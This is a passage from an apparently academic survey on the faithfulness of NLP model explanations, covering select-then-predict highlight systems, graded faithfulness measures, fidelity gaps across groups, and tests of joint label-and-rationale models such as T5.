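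Position is only one possible code. A selector could give the predictor commas for one label and periods for another. It could also signal one label by withholding any text relevant to the others, so that the predictor chooses it by default. The training objective doesn't rule out these codes. Lei and colleagues' penalties favor short, continuous highlights, and one at the start of every positive review would satisfy them.

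To test whether masks contain such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict each system's decision from the mask alone, a string of zeros and ones with none of the words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, with a dash where they could not get the training to work.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
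| AGNews (news topics) | 25 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50 | 69.11 | – | 54.23 |
| SST-2 (short sentences) | 50 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50 | 60.75 | – | 58.38 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.33 | 33.45 | – | 38.88 |
| 20News (newsgroup posts) | 5 | – | 9.45 | 11.11 |

The classifier beat chance in every case, though on Evidence Inference the margin for Lei and colleagues' system was only 0.12 points. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that this does not prove the predictors use the signal, only that there is no guarantee they don't. The classifier can also beat chance when the mask contains no code. For example, a mask is as long as its text, so its length can help predict the topic if articles on one topic tend to be longer. As Jain and colleagues describe FRESH, its final classifier receives only the extracted words, so it may not have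 access to their positions in the document.

A second test deals with part of this problem by comparing highlights with full texts. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict each system's decision from counts of certain punctuation marks and symbols, capital letters and total length. On IMDB, counts from the full reviews predicted the decision 51.22% of the time, barely above chance. Counts from the highlights chosen by Lei and colleagues' system did so 57.83% of the time, and counts from FRESH's highlights 52.46%. Highlight counts were more predictive than full-text counts for every system and dataset they tested, though sometimes by about a point or less. This is better evidence that highlights carry signals no reader would look for, but it still does not show that any predictor uses them.

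In the other kind of failure, the dominant selector, the highlight looks sensible, but the selector chooses the label from one part of the text and passes the predictor a different part that will lead it to the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The system wrongly labels the review negative because of the word "Iran", and the label would change if the film were about Hawaii. The selector highlights "disappointed" instead, because it learned from human highlights and people avoid citing a country as a reason to dislike a film.

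The predictor receives the word "disappointed" only when the selector passes it on, so it can't learn that the word is a weak clue and often follows "not". Suppose that 60 of every 100 reviews containing "disappointed" are negative. If the selector passes the word on only after classifying a review as negative, and is right nine times out of ten, then nine out of ten reviews that reach the predictor as "disappointed" are negative. The predictor will learn to treat the word as strong evidence, and the highlight will present it as the reason for a decision the selector had already made.

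Their other example is a long, mixed review of a book holder. One hypothetical system highlights only the word "nice" and answers "positive", while another highlights several sentences about the product's good and bad points. A customer might want to object that the verdict ignored the product's sturdiness. If only "nice" is highlighted, nobody can tell whether it did, because the selector read the whole review and may have decided the answer based on sturdiness before the predictor saw anything.

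Training the parts separately, as FRESH does, should make a private code less likely because the selector isn't rewarded for being easy to decode. FRESH scores lower than the other systems in the mask-only test on AGNews, IMDB, SST-2 and Elec, though not on Evidence Inference. However, separate training doesn't protect against a dominant selector. FRESH selects words by their importance to a classifier trained to label the full text, and the importance scores may be unfaithful to that classifier. NILE avoids settling on a label too early but loses accuracy when it relies on explanations alone, and a language model can write a program to fit an answer.

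Jacovi and Goldberg also criticize these systems for losing accuracy. On SST, the fall from 0.90 to 0.81 means that FRESH makes 90% more errors than a classifier that reads the full text. They point out that people can highlight their reasons without becoming less accurate. The comparison is a little unfair, because people highlight after reading everything. When Jain and colleagues showed readers only the passages that other people had highlighted, the readers answered 87% of one set of reading questions correctly.

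Jacovi and Goldberg trace all of these failures to a gap between what the system does and what readers assume it does. A reader may take a highlight as a summary on which the system based its decision, or as evidence for a decision it had already made. A select-then-predict system does not guarantee that either reading is correct. Its highlight could be a true summary only if the selector had no access to the task, and Jacovi and Goldberg write that no current model meets this condition. They therefore call for aligned faithfulness, which requires the system to behave as readers of its explanations expect, in addition to restricting the predictor.

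## Jacovi and Goldberg's argument for degrees of faithfulness

Before they criticized highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg asked in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* how to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers had no agreed definition of faithfulness. Each team tested for properties it thought a good explanation should have, and the tests were often inconsistent. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that all these tests depend on three assumptions about how models reason. They state the assumptions so that others can debate them, but do not defend them.

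### Three assumptions behind the tests

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Suppose two classifiers give the same label to every film review, but a method attributes one classifier's labels to adjectives and the other's to punctuation. Under the assumption, the method must be wrong about at least one classifier.

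It also follows that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. A set of if-then rules meant to explain a review classifier can also classify reviews, so researchers can measure how often the rules and the classifier agree. They call this rate fidelity. When an explanation cannot make predictions by itself, researchers can show people the input and the explanation and ask them to guess the model's answer.

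Taken literally, the model assumption is false. One program can calculate 8 × 3 by adding 8 three times, while another looks up the answer in a table. They always agree, but an accurate explanation method would explain them differently, and the test would wrongly count the difference against the method.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with the same output. For example, a model might label both "The acting was terrible" and "The acting was awful" negative. A method that highlights "terrible" in the first and "was" in the second would fail this test. One such failure disproves faithfulness, but proving it would require checking a vast number of inputs. The test is also hard to apply to language, because a word can't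 be changed by a tiny amount the way a number can.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning, and that each part contributes independently. Its corollary is that a heat map can be faithful under certain circumstances. Researchers test heat maps by erasure. Deleting the words with the highest scores should change the label, and deleting the words with the lowest scores should not. A heat map that gives "terrible" the highest score in "The acting was terrible" would pass if the model no longer labeled "The acting was" negative.

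However, words often do not contribute independently. "Terrible" has a different effect when it follows "not". In "terrible acting and an awful plot", deleting either adjective may leave the label negative, so a researcher who deleted one word at a time could conclude that neither mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that criticism of this assumption is justified. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that none of the three assumptions holds for large language models.

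### Why a yes-or-no standard fails every method

Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to search for counterexamples showing that a method was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect such searches to keep succeeding. They argue that an explanation loses information because it only approximates the model's reasoning. They also use the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A four-word review has only 2⁴ = 16 possible highlights, but a network can combine the four words in far more than 16 ways, so some different computations must share a highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that every method will misrepresent the model's reasoning on some inputs, and they call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find.

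If every method fails a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness, the standard cannot help anyone choose between them. A method that misrepresents one decision in a thousand and one that misrepresents half would both count as unfaithful.

This conclusion about usefulness is sound, but the pigeonhole argument proves less than they claim. A shared highlight can still be true of both computations, because an incomplete explanation is not necessarily false. Their view has stronger practical support, since researchers kept finding counterexamples and neural networks can behave erratically when the input changes slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg present it as an estimate that no method will soon meet the strict standard.

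### What counts as sufficient, and who decides

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore challenge researchers to develop a formal definition and tests that can show when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. They suggest grading methods by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. They also suggest grading by region of the input space, meaning a group of similar inputs or even a single input. If users could be fairly confident that the explanation of a particular decision was faithful, they could rely on it even though the method failed elsewhere.

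Later researchers have tried both. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores language models individually, and for the best of them, self-explanations corrected about a third of the wrong guesses that other models made about their behavior. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, turned the idea of a region into a search problem. They start with an input x₀, described by numbers, and an explanation of the model's output for it. They then ask how far from x₀ the same explanation still works:

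find the largest w such that f(x) ≥ θ for every x within w of x₀

Here f(x) is the fidelity of the explanation when applied to another input x, and "within w" means that each number in x differs from its counterpart in x₀ by at most w. The algorithm samples inputs from a region and checks whether their fidelity meets the threshold θ. It tries a larger region if they all pass and a smaller one if any fails. Someone has to choose θ first, and the mathematics does not determine whether it should be 0.75 or 0.95.

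Evaluators also have to choose what to measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identify three choices in tests that alter a model's input: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results into one score. They prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also says the choice of measure depends on the situation, and suggests that some kinds of input may require perfect faithfulness for safety reasons.

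Shanklin and colleagues show that the purpose of an explanation matters a great deal. In the United States, a lender that denies someone credit must state the principal reasons. To identify these reasons, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference applicant and dividing the difference among the applicant's characteristics. The lender then states the characteristics with the largest shares.

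In one invented case, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method divides the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, giving each 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But if the figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it would remove all 4 points, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The notice may faithfully reflect each characteristic's share of the score, but it isn't sufficient for an applicant looking for errors.

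The official interpretation of the legal rules requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it doesn't prescribe a method for selecting those reasons. Shanklin and colleagues would justify the choices this leaves open by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg do not discuss who should make these choices. If developers make them by default, they will set the threshold even though they benefit from a low one.

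### Averages and exceptions

A score for a whole method is usually an average, which can hide poor explanations for some people. Suppose a method explains decisions about 900 people from one group with 95% fidelity and decisions about 100 people from another with 60% fidelity. The average is 91.5%, so a judge who relied on it would overestimate the fidelity of the explanations for the smaller group.

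Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure this problem by subtracting the worst-served group's fidelity from the overall average, which gives 31.5 points in the example. They studied explanations of models that predicted income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below average. Training the explanation methods to treat groups more evenly narrowed the gaps but did not eliminate them.

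Those models used tabular data, but similar gaps occur with text. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applied six post-hoc explanation methods to five language models and compared the results for texts about women and men. Every method could produce explanations that were significantly more faithful for one gender than for the other. The gaps persisted when the models were trained only on unbiased data, so Dhaini and colleagues attribute them mainly to the methods.

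Separate scores for each group would expose such gaps, but a person can also be an exception within a group. Grading by region offers better protection in principle, because Dhurandhar and colleagues require every input in the region to meet the threshold, but their algorithm can check only a sample. A random sample of 1,000 inputs will almost certainly include a failure if 1% of the region's inputs fall below the threshold, but it will miss every failure about 90% of the time if only one input in 10,000 does. Dhurandhar and colleagues also offer a strategy that concentrates the search where fidelity looks low, which makes exceptions easier to find but doesn't guarantee finding them all.

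Graded faithfulness therefore suits a developer who examines thousands of decisions and can tolerate some bad explanations. It is less useful to a defendant, who has only one case and needs a way to tell whether that particular explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg mention such a method only as a possibility, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an "open validation problem".

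### What readers assume about an explanation

In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg raise a problem that better measurement would not solve. Drawing on social science, they divide the explanation of behavior into two parts. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events behind an action, and social attribution assigns an intention to it. For example, "She drank the water because she was thirsty" gives both a cause and an intention.

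People also attribute intentions to machines. If a translation system always uses masculine forms for "doctor", a user may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs.

On this account, faithfulness concerns only the causal part. An explanation can describe the chain of events accurately and still mislead a reader who assumes the wrong purpose behind it. Trojan explanations are one example, and modular networks, which are built from named blocks, provide another. A diagram can correctly show which blocks ran and in what order, but if a block named "count" has learned to do something other than counting, anyone who trusts the name will misunderstand the diagram.

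An explanation has aligned faithfulness if it accurately describes the causal chain behind a decision and the system also behaves as readers expect, given the intentions they attribute to it. Developers control the causal chain but not what readers attribute to it, so Jacovi and Goldberg want developers to start from readers' expectations and design the system to meet them. If readers take a highlight as a summary, the system must select it before making any decision, and it must contain all the information behind the decision. If readers take it as evidence, it must support a decision the system has already made and be sufficient for that decision.

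These expectations vary with the task and the use. Jacovi and Goldberg also worked them out by reasoning rather than by asking readers, so a developer who wanted to apply the definition would first have to find out what the system's own users assume.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a requirement for explanations, although it might seem an easier way to rule out a highlight made of commas, which would convince no one. They argue that plausibility serves the explainer's goal of persuading, while the user wants to understand how the model reached its decision. If the decision is wrong, a good explanation should expose the mistake, but a persuasive one may hide it. They compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie. Users who understand the steps a model took can judge whether those steps make sense.

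Aligned faithfulness carries a related risk. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that social attribution can promote plausibility without faithfulness. This would happen if a developer only made explanations look the way readers expect. The definition of aligned faithfulness rules this out by requiring the system itself to behave that way.

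### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a design for highlights that serve as evidence. Its steps are as follows:

1. The predictor reads the full text x and chooses a label, ŷ = predict(x).
2. The selector chooses a highlight h.
3. The system runs the predictor on the highlighted words alone and accepts the highlight only if predict(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

For example, if the predictor labels "The acting was terrible" negative, the selector might choose "terrible". The highlight passes if the predictor also labels that single word negative.

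The predictor must handle fragments of text, so Jacovi and Goldberg used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They also included randomly highlighted texts when training it for the task. Because the label comes from the full text, adding highlights doesn't reduce accuracy, apart from any effect of that extra training. The selector has no influence on the label, so Trojan explanations and dominant selectors are impossible. The system also checks its explanation against the predictor, which an ordinary predict-then-explain system doesn't do.

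But highlighted words can pass the check without being the reason for the label, because the check shows only that they are enough to produce it. Suppose the predictor reads the whole film review about Iran and answers "negative" because of the word "Iran". If it also labels "disappointed" negative on its own, that word passes the check, and a reader who took it as the reason for the label would be as misled as before. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight need not include everything the predictor considered.

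This design also qualifies their earlier claim that strict faithfulness is a unicorn. It guarantees that every highlight that passes is enough for the label. The guarantee can hold in each case, not just on average, because it covers so little.

### Contrastive highlights

Many highlights can pass the check, including trivial ones such as "nice", so the selector needs a way to find informative ones. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. Thirst explains why someone drank water instead of nothing, but not why they chose water over tea. The alternative, such as tea, is called the foil.

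In a classifier, the foil is a label that the model did not choose. A user who expected the foil ĉ instead of the model's label c highlights some words, h, that seem to support ĉ. If the predictor does not choose ĉ from those words, the user learns that the model does not treat them as sufficient evidence for it. If it does, the system searches for the smallest set of extra words, h_Δ, that restores the original label:

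predict(h ⊙ x) = ĉ

predict((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = c

The extra words explain why the model chose c over ĉ. An automatic version takes each of the other labels in turn as the foil and starts from the longest highlight that produces that label.

One of their examples is a news story headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". Its correct category is business, but the model labeled it science and technology. When the predictor received only the body of the story, it predicted business. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the label back to science and technology.

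### Three purposes

Jacovi and Goldberg judge an explanation's usefulness by whether it helps someone dispute a decision, debug a model or get advice. The Siemens story can illustrate all three purposes.

The contrastive highlight shows that the model recognized the business news in the body of the story, because the predictor chose business from the body alone. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a reader cannot dispute the label by claiming that the model missed this news. The reader could still object that one word in a headline should not outweigh the rest of the story.

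A developer debugging a model wants to know whether it relied on the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. In this case, the developer learns that "Siemens" alone can make the model predict the wrong label, and could check whether the name appears mostly in technology stories in the training data.

A user who wants advice does not know the correct category, but can see which words were enough to outweigh the evidence for business and can trust the model less if those words seem irrelevant.

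Whether a method is "sufficiently faithful" can depend on which of these purposes it serves. A developer can compare many highlights and discard a misleading one, but a person disputing a decision relies on the explanation of that decision. A method could therefore be faithful enough for debugging but not for disputes. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the three uses with examples but do not test whether people dispute, debug or decide better.

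### What follows for self-explaining systems

Jacovi and Goldberg do not accept claims of inherent interpretability without evidence, so they want researchers to apply the same tests to self-explaining systems, including pipelines, as to post-hoc methods. The tests must not rely on people's opinions of the explanations. They also must not rely on correct labels, because an explanation of a wrong answer should be as faithful as an explanation of a right one.

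Jacovi and Goldberg therefore support using imperfect explanations only if someone has measured how faithful they are for the model, task or region in question and shown that this is sufficient for the intended use. Their example of the useful but unfaithful heat map was meant to show that helpfulness is no substitute for faithfulness. They do not supply the measure, and the existing tests depend on assumptions that they do not defend. Until someone carries out a suitable test, their argument gives users no grounds for treating a self-explanation as an account of the model's reasoning. But it does not rule out any design in advance, and a joint model could prove sufficiently faithful on a task where a pipeline did not.

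## Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's defence of joint models

Wiegreffe and colleagues took a first step toward testing whether joint models are faithful in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (posted in 2020, published in 2021). They argue that pipelines do badly on tasks that need reasoning or background knowledge, and that joint models do better and pass two checks that any faithful explainer should pass.

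Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's evidence comes from T5-Base, a version of T5 with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which they trained further on human explanations. That evidence is now dated because today's large language models are far bigger.

### Why the pipelines did badly

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained several copies of T5-Base on e-SNLI and on both versions of CoS-E. Two copies formed a pipeline, and another was a joint model. On CoS-E, the pipeline's predictor received the answer choices as well as the rationale.

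They then gave the predictor rationales written by people, the pipeline's generator and the joint model. The last column of the table is for a different predictor, which read both the input and the human rationale. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Human rationale | Pipeline's rationale | Joint model's rationale | Human rationale plus input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 89.11 | 90.52 | 98.72 |
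| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84 | 53.47 | 62.00 | 90.42 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63 | 45.45 | 53.15 | 80.84 |

Part of the problem is that a pipeline's generator must infer the answer before it can explain it, as Kumar and Talukdar had noted, and here it was trained without the labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset whose sentences people have annotated for several tasks. A generator that reads only the sentence would write the same rationale for every task. NILE avoids this, but its approach is practical only when there are few labels.

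On CoS-E, the joint model's rationales led the predictor to the right answer about 8 percentage points more often than the pipeline's did. On e-SNLI, the gap was only 1.41 points. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the pipeline could learn each label's features on e-SNLI because the dataset has almost 550,000 training examples and three labels. CoS-E v1.0 has 7,610 training examples and 6,387 different answer options.

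These results show that the joint model's rationales reveal the answer better, but not that they give better reasons. T5 writes its label first, so the rationale can repeat it. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the joint model answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". Three of the four examples in the paper follow this pattern. This is label leakage, because a predictor can choose the right answer from such a sentence by matching words.

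The hamburger question also illustrates the other objection to pipelines, that a rationale alone may not be sufficient. The predictor is given only the human rationale about hamburgers, friends and "a good time", not the question, and has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion".

In this case it could guess correctly, since "a good time" is close to "have fun". A rationale such as "hamburgers are full of fat" would be harder, because it could support "tasty" if the question was why people enjoy hamburgers, or "indigestion" if the question was why someone felt ill after eating three.

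Showing the predictor the input as well as the rationale raised accuracy by 5.58 points on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on v1.11, but by only 1.05 on e-SNLI, where workers were told to write self-contained explanations. Some of the gain on v1.11 probably comes from bad annotation. For example, if the rationale for the answer "printer" is "health complications", the predictor does better with the question because it can ignore the rationale.

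Insufficiency also appears to have been the smaller problem. On CoS-E v1.0, withholding the question lowered performance by 5.58 points when a person had written the rationale. Replacing that rationale with one the pipeline generated lowered it by another 31.37 points. Most of the loss therefore came from poor rationales, and a stronger generator might produce better ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues had good evidence that these pipelines did badly, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that the design does not suit reasoning tasks.

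They also note that joint models have practical advantages: they are easy to build and use, are more accurate than pipelines, need half the parameters because one network both predicts the label and writes the rationale, and produce fluent, plausible rationales. The advantage in accuracy holds only against pipelines. On CoS-E v1.0 the joint model scored 64.84% and the pipeline 53.47%, but a T5 model that gave no explanations scored 69.16%. The joint model also scored lower than T5 without explanations on v1.11, by 6.14 points, and on e-SNLI, by 0.14 points.

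### A score for rationale quality

To test joint models further, Wiegreffe and colleagues needed a way to score many thousands of rationales automatically. They rejected measures that count words in common with a human explanation, because one answer can have many valid explanations. Their score is the improvement in accuracy that a rationale brings:

rationale quality = accuracy with input and rationale − accuracy with input alone

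Both accuracies come from copies of T5. The copy that reads rationales was trained on human-written ones. The score is a variant of simulatability that uses the correct label instead of the model's predicted label. One member of the team judged 60 rationales from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the score 82.5% of the time.

| Who or what wrote the rationale | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
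|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.77 | 21.26 | 19.09 |
| Pipeline | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |
| Joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |

The joint model scores better than the pipeline, but both scores are negative on every dataset. T5 did worse with a generated rationale than with none.

A negative score does not mean that a rationale is unfaithful. Suppose the joint model answers "tasty" to the hamburger question and explains that hamburgers taste good. That could be why it chose "tasty", yet the explanation would push the reader model toward a wrong answer and lower the score. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can come from a poor rationale or from a wrong label. The score therefore breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that a test of faithfulness should not depend on correct labels. The team used correct labels because, in their noise experiments, the model's own predictions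 often degenerated into unpredictable text.

The negative scores may also partly reflect how the reader model learned. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared explanations from two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One version only wrote explanations, while the other, a joint model, also predicted the label. A separate classifier then received each explanation along with the input. The datasets were e-SNLI and ECQA, a later set of explanations for CommonsenseQA.

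On ECQA, the classifier answered 33.8% of questions correctly without an explanation. When it had been trained only on human explanations, giving it generated ones lowered its accuracy to 25.3% (from the generation-only model) or 23.1% (from the joint model). After further training on generated explanations, its accuracy was 46.0% and 46.8%, respectively. A classifier trained only on human explanations has had little chance to learn to discount unreliable text, and the further training apparently taught it which parts of the generated explanations were useful. On e-SNLI, the same training helped less, and the classifier still did best without an explanation.

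Kunz and colleagues also rated 200 samples from each dataset themselves. On ECQA they found a valid line of reasoning in 28.5% of the generation-only model's explanations and in 10.7% of the joint model's, although the two sets helped the classifier about equally. For example, one question was about how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the models had to explain why "painful memories" was the wrong answer. The generation-only model wrote "Painful memories is not a feeling." The joint model wrote that a person afraid of being embarrassed "is called a bad person". Kunz and colleagues suggest that such nonsense could still help the classifier by hinting at other answers, such as embarrassment, but they did not test this.

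An explanation can therefore raise a classifier's accuracy without giving a good reason. Unlike in the T5 experiments, the joint design gave no clear advantage here, possibly because this joint model predicted its label through a separate output, so its explanation had no written label before it to repeat. Kunz and colleagues strongly advise against using generated explanations as evidence of how a model made a prediction.

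### Robustness equivalence

A joint model may produce its labels and rationales by unrelated means. Wiegreffe and colleagues reasoned that if the two are connected, disturbing the input should disrupt both at about the same point. They call this property robustness equivalence.

T5 represents each piece of input text as a list of numbers called an embedding. The team added normally distributed random noise to these numbers, with mean 0 and variance σ², and raised the variance step by step. At each level they recorded how many labels had changed, the accuracy of the labels and the quality scores of the rationales. If the labels changed while the rationales stayed stable, or the reverse, the two could not be strongly connected.

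On the hamburger question, the joint model kept answering "have fun" up to a noise variance of 15. Its rationale changed in wording but still supported the answer. At 20, the model no longer gave a label, and its rationale was "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 30, it just repeated the word "indigestion".

The averages showed the same pattern. On CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. On e-SNLI, most of the change in labels occurred between 15 and 30. The quality score rose again after its lowest point, apparently because the reader model ignored gibberish rationales and answered from the input. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treated every rationale beyond that point as unstable, and concluded that labels and rationales were strongly associated on all three datasets.

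But labels and rationales may have failed together because the noise stopped T5 from writing properly. T5 puts the word "explanation" between its label and its rationale. When heavy noise made it leave this word out, the team could not tell where the label ended, so they marked the label wrong. This is why accuracy fell to zero, even though guessing would have got a third of the CoS-E v1.0 questions right. On one question, the output at a variance of 20 still began with the correct answer, "transfer of information", but the team marked it wrong because it lacked the separating word.

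Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a similar weakness in this kind of noise. They gave a small version of Gemma 2, a Google language model, an illogical statement and asked it to confirm that the statement was illogical. With noise added, the model assigned about the same probability to both possible answers. When they replaced the words that made the statement illogical, the model switched to the other answer. The noise had impaired the model's ability to do the task rather than changing one relevant fact, as the replacement did.

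Averages can also hide a mismatch. If noise spoiled the labels on 30 of 100 questions and the rationales on a different 30, the two curves would fall together even though no question had both spoiled. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not specify how closely the curves had to match. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) criticize both of the team's tests for loose thresholds and for design choices that the team neither justified nor varied.

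Another of the team's own examples shows that a joint model can pass the robustness equivalence test with an explanation that gives no reason for its answer. The question was what a computer might cause for a person who uses it to talk to their granddaughter. The model answered "stress" (the correct answer is "happiness") and explained that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter". Up to a variance of 15, the label stayed the same and the rationale changed only slightly, then both collapsed at 20.

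### Feature importance agreement

The other check concerns which input words matter. If a rationale is connected to its label, the words that are important for one should be important for the other. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured importance with gradients, which show how quickly an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount:

importance of word i = Σₖ ‖∇ᵢ sₖ‖₁

Here sₖ is the score that T5 gave to the k-th word of its output. The gradient ∇ᵢ sₖ lists how strongly that score responds to each number in the embedding of input word i, and the bars denote the sum of the sizes of those responses. Adding up these sums over the words of the label gives input word i's importance to the label, and doing the same over the words of the rationale gives its importance to the rationale.

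The team then masked the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each input and trained a new joint model on the masked texts. Inputs in e-SNLI average about 20 tokens, so this meant masking roughly two to six. For comparison, they also masked the same share of tokens at random.

They first tested whether gradients identify the words that matter. Masking the words the gradients marked as important to the label lowered label accuracy more than masking random words did, and the equivalent check for rationales also succeeded. However, two ways of calculating importance did about equally well on CoS-E v1.0 but agreed on average on only 17% of the words in the top 10%, so passing the check does not establish which words mattered most.

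For the main test, they swapped the two lists. Masking the words important to the rationale also lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the words important to the label. Masking the words important to the label lowered rationale quality more than random masking did. Both results held on all three datasets.

The standard was again low, because the team would have counted a clear difference from random masking in just one direction as agreement. Random masking removes many words like "the" and "a", while gradients probably select more words that carry meaning, and removing those could hurt performance on almost any task. Retraining also changes what the experiment measures. It shows that a new model performs worse without the masked words, which doesn't quite show that the original model used them.

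On the hamburger question, the label depended heavily on the answer choice "have fun", while the rationale depended more evenly on the whole input, with peaks at words such as "trying".

### The same words for different reasons

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both checks as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They present the results as a sign that joint models have the potential to be faithful, and as a step toward placing them on Jacovi and Goldberg's graded scale of faithfulness.

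That caution is justified, because a label and a rationale can depend on the same words without the rationale describing the decision. Suppose a model labels the swing pair neutral because it has learned that hypotheses with words like "mother" and "daughter" are usually neutral, and it never compares them with the premise. It also needs those words to write that "child" does not imply "daughter". Masking them or adding enough noise would damage both the label and the rationale, so the model could pass both checks with a false explanation.

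T5 writes its rationale after its label in a single string of text, which creates another connection between the two, since a change in the label can change the rationale. A predict-then-explain system has the same connection, but nobody considers its explanations faithful on that basis.

The checks are evidence against one extreme possibility, that a joint model produces rationales independently of the words behind its labels. But they only compare where the label and the rationale get their information, so they could not distinguish a true account of the decision from a false one that mentions the same words.

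It is doubtful that robustness equivalence is even necessary for faithfulness. Writing a grammatical sentence is harder than choosing one of three labels, so a faithful model's explanations might start to become ungrammatical under noise while its labels were still stable.

### Larger models

Researchers kept using T5 to study joint models. *FRAME* (2022), which evaluates ways of measuring whether a rationale is consistent with its label, focuses on joint models built from T5. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) trained 402 T5 models and 302 versions of OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, to output labels and explanations together. It examines how well these models perform on unfamiliar datasets, not whether their labels and explanations are connected.

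Parcalabescu and Frank extended the idea of feature importance agreement to 11 language models, most of them with between 7 and 40 billion parameters. Their measure, CC-SHAP, hides different combinations of input words to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer, and does the same for the explanation. It then compares the two sets of contributions on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means they have the same pattern.

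On e-SNLI, average scores for explanations that followed the answer ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. The chat-trained versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral scored higher than the original versions. The smallest LLaMA 2 model, for example, scored −0.11 before chat training and 0.13 after it. Model size made no clear difference. These scores are hard to compare with T5's results, which look much better, because T5 had trained on e-SNLI's explanations and only had to do better than random masking.

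Parcalabescu and Frank say that their test and earlier ones, including those of Wiegreffe and colleagues, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because a model could give consistent outputs even if the computations behind its answers and its explanations shared no parameters.

Yeo and colleagues ran a model on a question, then on an edited version with a different answer, such as one in which a room's blue curtains had become red. They then copied a single internal state from the original run into the edited run and measured how far this restored the original answer. Repeating this for each word and each layer produced a map of the states that mattered to the answer. They made a similar map for the explanation and compared the two, again on a scale from −1 to 1.

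Yeo and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using 100 questions per task. On CoS-E, their measure gave scores from 0.13 to 0.39, and the chat version scored higher than the original at every size. These scores suggest some overlap between the computations behind answers and explanations. However, their measure put the 9- and 27-billion-parameter chat models almost level, at 0.39 and 0.37, while CC-SHAP gave them 0.89 and 0.15 on the same task. A developer's choice between the two models could therefore depend on which measure they used.

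The evidence from larger models is therefore mixed. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), a larger comparison across several model families, reports that the features behind an answer often differ from those its explanation emphasizes. It also shows that training a model to prefer explanations with a closer match can increase the agreement without losing accuracy, and that this works better than ordinary training on the same data. Such training could make explanations more truthful, but it also makes the agreement score weaker evidence that they are, because a model could learn to draw on the right words without accurately describing how it used them.

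### Testing the process that explanations describe

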